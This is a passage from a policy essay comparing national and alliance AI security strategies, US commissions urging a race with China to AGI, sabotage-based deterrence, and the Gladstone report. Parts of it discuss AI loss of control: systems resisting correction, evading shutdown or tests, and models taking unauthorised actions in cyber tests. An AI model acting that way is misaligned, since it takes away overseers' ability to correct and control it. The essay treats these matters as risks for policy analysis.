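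The remedies in Germany's strategy include screening foreign investment and using state "anchor contracts", which make the government a dependable early customer for companies with critical technology. Germany also planned to decide which technologies needed national or European capabilities. But the government intended to carry out the whole strategy "at no additional cost to the overall federal budget", which seriously limits any attempt to compete in AI because the computing power alone is expensive.

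The German government is more specific than Japan's on arms control. It supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "that are not under any human control". The word "any" makes the ban narrow, since a manufacturer could argue that a weapon with a distant supervisor and a stop button falls outside it. The ban also applies only to a decision to field a weapon without human control, so it does not cover a system that people meant to control and then could not.

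The strategy treats other dangers as existential, including the climate crisis and cyberattacks, the latter for critical infrastructure in an emergency. Like Japan's strategy, it has a category that could include catastrophic AI risk but leaves that risk out. Germany's omission is somewhat more telling, because the dangers of advanced AI were a subject of public debate by June 2023.

### German decisions in 2026

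The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, adopted its first military strategy in April 2026. *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026) is the public part of that strategy and of the force plan derived from it. Large sections remain classified, according to DW's *Germany unveils first-ever military strategy for Bundeswehr* (2026). Military planners may therefore have considered AI failures that the public text does not mention.

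Outside the government, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats, makes a fuller case for military AI in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*. The paper argues that AI could close gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities and relieve its shortage of personnel, provided Germany has a secure pool of data, trustworthy national and European institutions, and models trained for military purposes. The condition is again sovereignty, and an army that uses AI to make up for missing soldiers would have more reason than the Pentagon to worry about a supplier withdrawing its models.

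The larger change was the government's decision to found an AI security institute, which Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026) reported on 8 June 2026. Germany's National Security Council made the decision, and the institute is meant to help the government judge the opportunities and risks of modern AI models, according to the wire report *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026). Ukrinform's *У Німеччині створять Інститут безпеки штучного інтелекту* adds that it will help protect German cyberspace. The following month, the chancellor chaired a council meeting before NATO's Ankara summit that discussed AI again, along with the war in Ukraine, according to *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Ukraine und KI* (2026).

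In three years, AI had moved from a list of research topics to the agenda of Germany's highest security body. The institute's remit covers both the models and the people who might use them in attacks, so it could test whether a model evades instructions or oversight. However, the announcements describe the risks only in general terms.

### France before and after ChatGPT

France published a national strategic review on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and another on 14 July 2025. In the 2022 review, President Emmanuel Macron's government made "influence" a strategic function equal in status to nuclear deterrence, responding to disinformation campaigns against France, particularly in Africa. AI appeared in that review mainly as one of several technologies that might make such campaigns, and conventional war, more effective.

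By 2025 the French government was preparing for the possibility of a major war in Europe by 2030. One of the second review's objectives is scientific and technological excellence to support French and European sovereignty. In 2024 the armed forces ministry had created an agency for defence AI to develop systems under French control. France can pursue independence further than most European states because it has a leading AI developer, Mistral AI, as well as an arms industry and nuclear forces that were also built for independence.

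French policy on human control of weapons predates both reviews. In 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would not let a fully autonomous machine beyond human control make life-and-death decisions. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones that remain under a commander's authority. Like the German ban, this policy determines which weapons the state intends to build, but it is less useful for controlling general-purpose models, which may behave in ways their developers did not intend.

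### India without a single strategy

India had published no comprehensive national security strategy by 2025, so analysts must infer its position on AI from doctrine, institutions, purchasing rules and votes. This evidence shows what officials have done about AI, but not how they rank it against other dangers. A minister's speech may also reflect only one department's opinion, whereas a national strategy would have required several departments to agree.

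India appears to be pursuing a programme of military AI adoption. In 2019 its defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council under the minister and an agency to run projects, with about 1 billion rupees a year. In July 2022 the ministry presented 75 military AI products, including tools for surveillance, logistics and autonomous systems. The government ties this work to its wider policy of making weapons at home, which suggests that it wants AI both to strengthen the military and to reduce reliance on imports.

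India treats China as both a military rival and a supplier. In 2023 it barred makers of military drones from using Chinese components, out of concern that the parts could leak information. India cooperates with the United States on defence technology, but it is not a treaty ally and has long bought weapons from several countries, including Russia. It therefore seeks a broader form of sovereignty than Germany does, one that leaves it free to disagree with any major supplier.

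India's clearest text on AI failure is a framework for "Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", which General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, launched in October 2024. It sets out criteria for judging whether military systems are reliable and robust, safe and secure, transparent, fair and protective of privacy. These criteria address accidents. A tester could also use them to look for a system that resists correction, but none of them is specific to that danger.

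India has been wary of binding international limits. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It argued that the issue should be handled in the existing talks on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. A country that doubts its neighbours would comply with a treaty has a reason to prefer its own tests, although those tests would not limit the neighbours' systems.

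### Australia, Canada and South Korea

Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy, the first in a series planned for every two years, aims to deny an adversary the ability to project force against the country from the north. Concern about China's military build-up is the main reason for it. AI and autonomy fall under the second part of AUKUS, Australia's technology and submarine pact with Britain and the United States, so Australia expects to get much of its advanced capability from its allies. In 2021, Australian defence scientists published a method for ethical AI that covers responsibility, trust and legal review.

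Canada's defence policy of April 2024, *Our North, Strong and Free*, lists disruptive technology among the trends changing the country's security, alongside climate change in the Arctic and aggression by Russia and other states. A separate 2024 defence AI strategy aims for the armed forces to use AI throughout their work by 2030, and includes ethics, safety and trust as one of its areas of work. Later that year Canada founded an AI safety institute under the industry ministry rather than the defence ministry, much as Britain put its own institute in a technology department.

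South Korea has an unusually concrete reason to want military AI because its army relies on conscripts, its population of young men is shrinking, and it faces a large North Korean force across a fortified border. The government of Yoon Suk Yeol, which issued a national security strategy in June 2023, planned to use AI to combine crewed and uncrewed forces. In September 2024 Seoul hosted a summit on military AI at which about sixty states supported a non-binding plan for responsible use. The plan calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China sent representatives but did not endorse it.

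### NATO and the ability to switch a system off

NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, which sets out the alliance's purposes, treats emerging technologies as a group. It states that "technological primacy increasingly influences success on the battlefield" and warns that China wants to control important technologies and supply chains. This position is close to the American view of AI as an advantage. The wording is probably broad because all members must agree to the text.

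NATO adopted a more detailed AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024 to take account of generative AI and its use in disinformation. Both versions rest on six principles, including lawfulness, reliability and "governability". Governability requires that users be able to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour.

This principle is the most direct treatment of control in any of these defence texts. It requires a means of stopping a system that does something nobody asked for. As a design requirement, however, it assumes that the off switch will work, even on a model that has copied itself elsewhere or conceals what it is doing.

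The table covers the four questions for each government and for NATO. It includes policies outside the main strategies where those are clearer.

| Government or alliance | What AI should give | Threat | Accident or loss of control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2022 | Better intelligence analysis, using "new technologies such as artificial intelligence" | Stolen research and disinformation, not tied to AI | Neither | Talks on rules for autonomous weapons |
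| Germany, 2023 and 2026 | Stronger cybersecurity | Cyberattacks and "one-sided dependencies" | Ban on weapons "not under any human control" | Research, then an AI security institute |
| France, 2019 to 2025 | Military strength and sovereignty | War in Europe, disinformation, foreign dependence | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | A defence AI agency |
| India, 2019 to 2024 | Home-made military capability | China as rival and supplier | Accident, through tests of trustworthiness | AI projects and limits on Chinese parts |
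| Australia, 2021 to 2024 | Advanced capability through allies | China's military build-up | Accident, through ethical and legal review | Joint work under AUKUS |
| Canada, 2024 | Forces that use AI throughout | Russia and disruptive technology | Accident, under ethics, safety and trust | A defence AI strategy |
| South Korea, 2023 and 2024 | Strength with fewer soldiers | North Korea | Human control of nuclear decisions | Mixed crewed and uncrewed forces |
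| NATO, 2021 to 2024 | "Technological primacy" | China, Russia and disinformation | Accident, with "disengagement or deactivation" | Shared principles and testing |

### Why the texts differ

The date of drafting only partly explains how much a strategy says about AI. Japan's strategy was written before the public had experience of ChatGPT and Germany's came after, yet both give AI about a sentence. German policy changed later, as models became more capable and governments began testing them. Because drafting takes months, a strategy can also be out of date when it is published.

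Industry and alliances explain more of the differences between these strategies. France has a national AI developer and writes about independence, while Australia plans to obtain much of its technology from its allies. Japan and Germany fall in between, since both have strong manufacturers but rely on the United States for protection. Like British ministers, they prefer to discuss dependence without naming an American supplier.

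Legal limits on the armed forces probably affect what the strategies say about military uses of AI. Japan keeps an "exclusively national defense-oriented policy" and rules out pre-emptive strikes. Germany describes the Bundeswehr as "a parliamentary army", whose missions abroad must comply with the constitution. Governments under such rules have good reason to write about intelligence, cyber defence and bans on certain weapons before faster targeting. But these limits don't explain why the strategies omit how an AI system might escape control, since no constitution prevents a government from describing that.

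### Borrowed wording

The United States and its allies borrow vocabulary from one another. The Government of Japan writes of a "historical inflection point", a favourite phrase of Joe Biden, whose own strategy had appeared two months earlier. American officials often use "free and open Indo-Pacific", which began as a Japanese slogan. Germany's description of China as a partner, competitor and rival comes from a 2019 European Union paper.

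US allies copied American AI policy most closely on the control of AI systems. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which required the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's principle of governability, agreed in October 2021, repeats this requirement almost word for word. Japan and Germany did not, however, repeat the American claim to lead the world in AI.

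That comparison is limited because Japan and Germany wrote their strategies while Biden was president, before the Trump administration asked allies to support American AI and adopt American standards. Among the strategies discussed here, Japan's revision will be the first from a close Asian ally since Trump's December 2025 strategy. If it presents joint AI research mainly as a way to keep ahead of China, American influence will be a likely explanation, though Japan's own dispute with Beijing could also account for it.

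## Congressional commissions and the call to race China to AGI

America's allies copied its wording on the control of AI systems but not its claim to lead the world in AI. Two commissions created by Congress have made much of the case for that claim. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI urged the government to compete with China in all areas of AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI specifically.

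### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the first commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The act required the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The commission also had to consider ethics, the law of war and the risk of escalation, but its main task was based on the assumption that the country needed more AI.

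Senior members of congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the defense secretary chose two, and the commerce secretary chose one. The commission's *Final Report* lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. Other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who held senior posts at Microsoft and Google respectively.

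In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those same four companies for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. Congress had wanted commissioners who knew how to build AI, and many people with that knowledge worked in industry. The commissioners' employers stood to gain if the government bought more AI and computing power, which gives readers a reason to check the report's argument closely, though the contracts do not show that the commissioners wrote it to win business. The commission held its early meetings in private, until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that open-meetings law applied.

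The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They argued that AI would change both economic and military power. Work said that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort", particularly between great powers, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. The commissioners also argued that China was the first country since the Second World War to threaten the technological lead on which American power rests, and that the US government lacked the organisation and money to respond. They concluded that Washington should spend far more on AI and make the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025.

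They wanted annual spending on AI research to rise, with civilian spending doubling every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026 and military spending reaching at least $8 billion. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* quotes them calling a $40 billion investment a "modest down payment" and adds that they expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions.

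The commissioners' report clearly frames AI as a competition between countries, but not as a race to a single finish line. They wrote that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon", which would end when someone landed. They expected countries to compete for decades over chips, talent, data and many separate uses of AI.

On safety, the commissioners called for "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning good evidence that a system will work as intended. They recommended more testing and more research on reliability, mostly to prevent accidents, in the sense used in earlier sections. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because they thought Russia and China would probably break it and nobody could reliably check compliance. They believed commanders could use such weapons lawfully if people authorised their use and engineers had tested them properly. For nuclear weapons,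 however, they wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise a launch and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

### From recommendations to law

The commissioners supplied draft legislation with many of their proposals, which made it easier for Congress to act. The table follows seven of them.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion in support for American chipmaking | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies |
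| Joint limits with Japan and the Netherlands on selling chipmaking tools to China | US rules in October 2022, then Japanese and Dutch rules in 2023 |
| Shared computing power for university researchers | A pilot programme from January 2024 |
| A declaration that only humans may authorise nuclear use | A similar commitment in the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review |
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research | Spending was still only a few billion dollars a year in 2025 |
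| A White House technology council under the vice president | Not created |
| A national academy to train digital staff for government | Not created |

Congress and two presidents mostly adopted the proposals that hindered China or helped American industry, but did not create the proposed institutions or provide most of the proposed research money. The commission was not the only cause of the policies that were adopted. Congress had already authorised the chip subsidies in January 2021, two months before the final report, and a chip shortage during the pandemic gave legislators another reason to fund them.

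### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project the same month, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, became the project's chief executive. Schmidt borrowed the name from a study of American strategy that Henry Kissinger directed for the Rockefeller family's foundation in the 1950s. The project publishes advice for officials, holds a large annual AI exhibition in Washington and employs several of the commission's former staff.

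As a private body, it lacks the commission's legal mandate and its duty to meet in public. It kept the commission's central argument that the United States must out-compete China in technology, and it has since urged officials to prepare for AGI. Schmidt has been more ambivalent. In an August 2025 newspaper essay with Selina Xu, he warned that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using ordinary AI.

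### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a permanent body with twelve members. Congress created it in 2000, while opening trade with China, to watch the results, as commissioner Mike Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and then sends Congress a report with recommendations.

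In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it. This was the commission's top recommendation, and it appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the defense secretary give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill certain defence orders before any others. A data centre for the programme could then get chips or electrical equipment ahead of a commercial customer.

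Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He also said that "China is racing towards AGI".

The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI:

- The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.
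- State-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion.
- About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, and by some measures two of those models had come close to GPT-4.
- Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI directly, most often for autonomous vehicles.

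The same chapter shows that China was behind in capabilities it would need to race to AGI. Its chipmakers were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the chairman of Alibaba said Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones. The commissioners also reported that censorship might hold Chinese models back, and that Chinese leaders might hesitate to trust military advice from AI.

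None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all of them in the recommendations to race for it. Lovely compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but the Soviets turned out to have only four to the United States' dozens.

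Lovely also lists technical mistakes, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. The most serious is that the commissioners define AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second, so an official running the programme would not know when it had succeeded.

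Seth, a commenter on the article, doubted that China was racing but also found the criticism flawed. Seth argued that a government's private aims could have changed greatly since 2017, and that the mistakes matter little if AGI would be as important as the commissioners believed. Both points are fair, and the commissioners may also have seen secret evidence in their classified briefings. But they were asking Congress to begin a race, so it was up to them to show that China was racing. Lovely's best reply is that a well-staffed commission looking for Chinese threats would probably have published good evidence if it had any.

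### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Within a year, the commission was still arguing for being first, but now mainly in quantum computing. The introduction to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) names AI and quantum computing as technologies that could speed up China's military and intelligence work. The commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners also wanted a large quantum programme, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes their claim that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

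The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can run or adapt the model. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main AI proposals and mentions no AGI programme. The commissioners want independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not leave American customers short.

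Two House investigations that reported in the same month still described a contest with China, but the dangers they warned of were dependence and theft. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and called their distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The House select committee on China concluded that Beijing "wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

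The government never set up the programme the commission wanted. In November 2025 Donald Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. The order creating it compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI.

### Whether AGI is near and a lead would last

The case for a state race to AGI depends on four premises: AGI is near, the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage, China is racing for it, and a state programme would win.

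The first looks stronger than it did in 2024. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, finds that models cannot yet produce their own successors without human help but may be getting close. If they could, progress might speed up sharply. That would not guarantee a system that matches people at everything, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) makes no judgment on whether or when AGI will arrive. But a government would be unwise to plan as if AGI were decades away.

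The premise about a lasting advantage is much less certain, and Rhodium treats it as the central dispute in American policy. Anthropic and others who favour strict chip controls believe that self-improving AI could give whoever is ahead a decisive lead, because each model would build a better one before rivals caught up. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of the chipmaker NVIDIA in November 2026, was prominent among those who see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development that will have gradual effects.

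The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the doubters. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with help from stolen American designs. AI may be even easier to copy. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training a new model on an existing one's answers. If so, China could obtain part of any American breakthrough soon after it went on sale. A secret programme would leak more slowly, but it would lose the customers whose payments now fund much of the research.

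In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. His analysis is more realistic than the 2024 recommendation, which assumed that a country that acquired AGI would benefit from it. A country might build AGI first and then use it poorly or fail to control it.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Part of the confusion comes from translation. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the review commission itself, Luong (2026) explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to AI with broad abilities, which might or might not match human intelligence. Luong describes a policy of spreading AI through factories, public services and research, which the State Council made its central aim in August 2025 under the name "AI+". According to Luong, Chinese leaders expect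 to win through wide use and constant improvement, not through "a single breakthrough model".

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached the same conclusion in testimony to the House select committee, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He said Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Wire China calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

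An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, disagrees and argues that the Communist Party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the ultimate goal. His statement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants but weaker evidence of what the Party wants, because executives also talk this way to attract investors and staff.

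Spending and computing power fit the sceptics' view better. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on capital investment in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate of the Chinese figure is $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and it would be odd for a government to allow this if it expected the next model to bring it lasting dominance.

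Luong leaves open whether China's approach to AGI reflects a real preference or an adaptation to American export controls on chips. If it is an adaptation, Chinese policy could change once the country has enough computing power. Rhodium estimates that the ratio of American computing capacity to what Chinese companies can use could peak at seven in 2027, then fall to between three and five by 2030 if Washington lets them rent American chips. With strict controls, the ratio in 2030 could be anywhere from five to seventeen, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

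The public evidence therefore shows that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but it does not show a Chinese equivalent of the programme the commission proposed. Seth's comment also suggests that the Chinese government may decide whether to race partly based on what the US does. If so, an American crash programme could make Helberg's claim true. Researchers have also studied this effect with formal models of races.

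### Whether a state programme would win

A state programme could protect model weights from spies better than most companies can, and a DX rating could shorten the wait for scarce equipment. A state programme could also stop American companies from cutting corners on safety to beat one another, although the commissioners did not give this as a reason for one.

The American effort probably did not lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than a tenth of what the four companies invested in 2025. A government project could slow down the private American companies, which were already ahead of their Chinese competitors, by moving staff and chips into a new organisation.

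Winning the race to AGI might not win the wider competition either. Luong warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in ability and still lose users around the world and the power to set technical standards. Factories that use cheap Chinese models produce data that developers can use to improve later models, and a secret laboratory would not prevent this.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the best-known argument against an open bid for AGI, which is that a rival would act to stop an American Manhattan Project before it succeeded. Schmidt, who chaired the first commission, wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

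They argue that such a programme could threaten China's survival, so its leaders would have strong reasons to stop it early. If it worked, the United States might gain the power to disarm or dominate China. If the Americans lost control of their system, China could suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else. China could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Washington would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

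Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if each side understood that an attempt to gain dominance would fail. They still want the United States to compete, and they recommend more domestic chipmaking and tighter control over where advanced chips go. Schmidt's position is therefore closer to his commission's than it first appears, since the commission wanted broad leadership in AI and did not propose a race to AGI.

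Analysts at RAND, among others, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival succeeded, based on uncertain intelligence about how close it was. A developer might also make the crucial advance through a better algorithm that needs no huge new data centre, or spread the work over many sites. An attack might delay the rival by only a few months and start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that a state may hold back if it merely thinks sabotage is likely.

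The critics are persuasive about stability. Two governments that each fear a sudden breakthrough, and cannot see clearly into the other's laboratories, could easily attack too soon. But this does not support the Manhattan Project proposal, because a rival would still have reasons to sabotage the project even if doing so would be dangerous and might fail. American analysts already reason this way about China. At an online event on his report, Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI effort, including strikes on data centres.

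Chinese planners could apply the same reasoning to an American programme whose stated purpose was to build AGI first. American companies' data centres already face some of this danger, but a declared national race would remove any doubt about the government's intentions. The two steps the review commission proposed in 2024 would speed up contracts and supplies, but neither would protect the programme from attack or keep an AGI under control.

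## The Gladstone report for the State Department

The State Department received a study whose three authors wanted Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and to require a government licence for large models below that limit. Nine months later, the U.S.-China review commission recommended nearly the opposite when it asked Congress to fund a race to AGI.

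### How the study came about

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI start-up before they founded Gladstone AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced them in 2020 that models would keep getting more capable as developers used more computing power. They began briefing American officials the next year. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said another team or department was responsible for handling them, according to TIME. In late 2021 the brothers found a State Department bureau that already worked on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and was willing to take up the subject.

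The State Department commissioned the report in two steps, so sources date the commission to either October or November 2022. The bureau invited bids in October, and public records cited by TIME date the $250,000 contract to November. Gladstone's announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October. The department had therefore decided to order the study before ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

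The brothers wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive. Jeremie Harris described the method in *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with GZERO Media. The more than 200 people consulted included executives, safety researchers and staff building new capabilities at the leading AI companies, as well as academics, auditors and sceptics of AI risk. Gladstone also held workshops at which government weapons experts looked for flaws in its analysis and recommendations. The authors chose the people they consulted partly through personal contacts, so the interviews are not a representative survey.

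### Weaponization and loss of control

Under weaponization, the report includes AI that designs biological weapons, runs disinformation campaigns, or finds and exploits unknown software flaws. In one scenario, someone types a command to crash the North American electric grid without leaving a trace. According to VentureBeat, the report did not claim that any existing system could do this, only that there were early signs of progress. Claude Mythos has since made the evidence on hacking much stronger.

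A company can refuse a dangerous request only while it controls the model, and someone who steals or downloads the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that a developer who releases a model openly and later learns that someone has weaponized it "can't take it back".

The argument about loss of control starts from the idea that a very capable system will look for effective ways to reach its goals. Staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing interference help with most goals, so a system whose goals differ from what people intended would have reason to resist correction, and a capable enough system might succeed. Harris and colleagues cite a 2019 mathematical paper, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which proves a version of this for simplified environments. The proof supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because it concerns agents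 that choose the best possible action for a fixed goal, and real AI models may not behave like that.

The Gladstone report acknowledged that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. This was a serious gap in 2024, and later events have partly filled it. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Some of those actions caused real-world harm or could have done. The developers could still step in, so the incidents were accidents rather than full loss of control. They nevertheless show that a model can exceed its instructions and affect the world outside the laboratory.

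Harris and colleagues thought competition made both dangers worse. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profits, each company has a strong reason to spend on speed before safety. In *On the Gladstone Report*, a long review, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2024) agrees but finds the account of loss of control incomplete. He argues that people could also hand power to AI systems that work as intended, because anyone who refused would lose to competitors who handed it over.

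### Estimates from five to ten people

The report's probability estimates are its weakest evidence. Gladstone privately asked technical staff at frontier AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Egan reports in the CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone called these estimates informal and probably biased.

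Krietzberg reports in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people. Harris described 20 percent as something of an outlier but said that people working on the most advanced systems always gave higher numbers. Five to ten answers are too few to show what the staff of several large companies believed.

The question was also vague. Mowshowitz points out that an election can have global and irreversible effects, so an AI campaign that decided one might count. He finds 4 percent believable for a disaster that kills at least a thousand people or costs $200 billion, but thinks the same range would make no sense for human extinction. No such disaster occurred in 2024, but this is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, because even the most worried person put the chance of one at 20 percent.

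A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts is better evidence that concern went beyond Gladstone's contacts. According to Fortune, the typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. Those estimates were not limited to one year, as Gladstone's were, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

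### Five stages, from interim rules to a treaty

The authors wanted the executive branch to act first, because they feared that AI would advance faster than the normal policy process. Over one to three years, it would:

- set up an AI Observatory to monitor the field;
- impose interim safety and security rules on developers;
- create a task force to oversee those rules;
- tighten controls on advanced chips and the rest of the AI supply chain.

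The Gladstone report suggested exploring a link between chip export licences and built-in technology that could reveal large training runs. It considered using existing laws for the interim rules, such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, but noted that these laws might not apply. In that case, it proposed asking companies to follow the rules voluntarily.

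In the next stage, the government would prepare for incidents by training officials, agreeing on warning signs and writing contingency plans. Gladstone, which sells AI briefings to government employees, had a commercial interest in the training. The government would then fund safety research, including work on alignment methods that would still work for AGI, and develop testing standards. Gladstone warned that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. A capable model might also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

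The fourth stage, four or more years away, required Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and license developers. Developers would be liable for harm from their systems and could face criminal penalties for the worst breaches. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licences or halt work across the industry, and companies could later sue for losses if the order proved unjustified. The report also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

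Finally, a treaty would extend these limits to other countries, and an International AI Agency would check compliance. The United States and its allies would jointly control the supply chain. Mowshowitz's main objection to this stage is that the report does not explain why China would join a regime designed partly to restrict its access to chips. If China stayed out and could make enough chips itself, a strict cap would restrain American companies but not their main rivals.

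### Breakout time

Harris and colleagues define the breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, an AI system equal to the best existing one. Nuclear experts use a similar term for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. In both cases, the aim is to give governments time to notice and respond.

The report's example is a regime that keeps the breakout timeline for a GPT-4 equivalent at 18 months or more under worst-case assumptions. Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so an actor training an equivalent model in that time would have to average roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. If training used 40 percent of that speed,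 about 1,100 chips would be enough.

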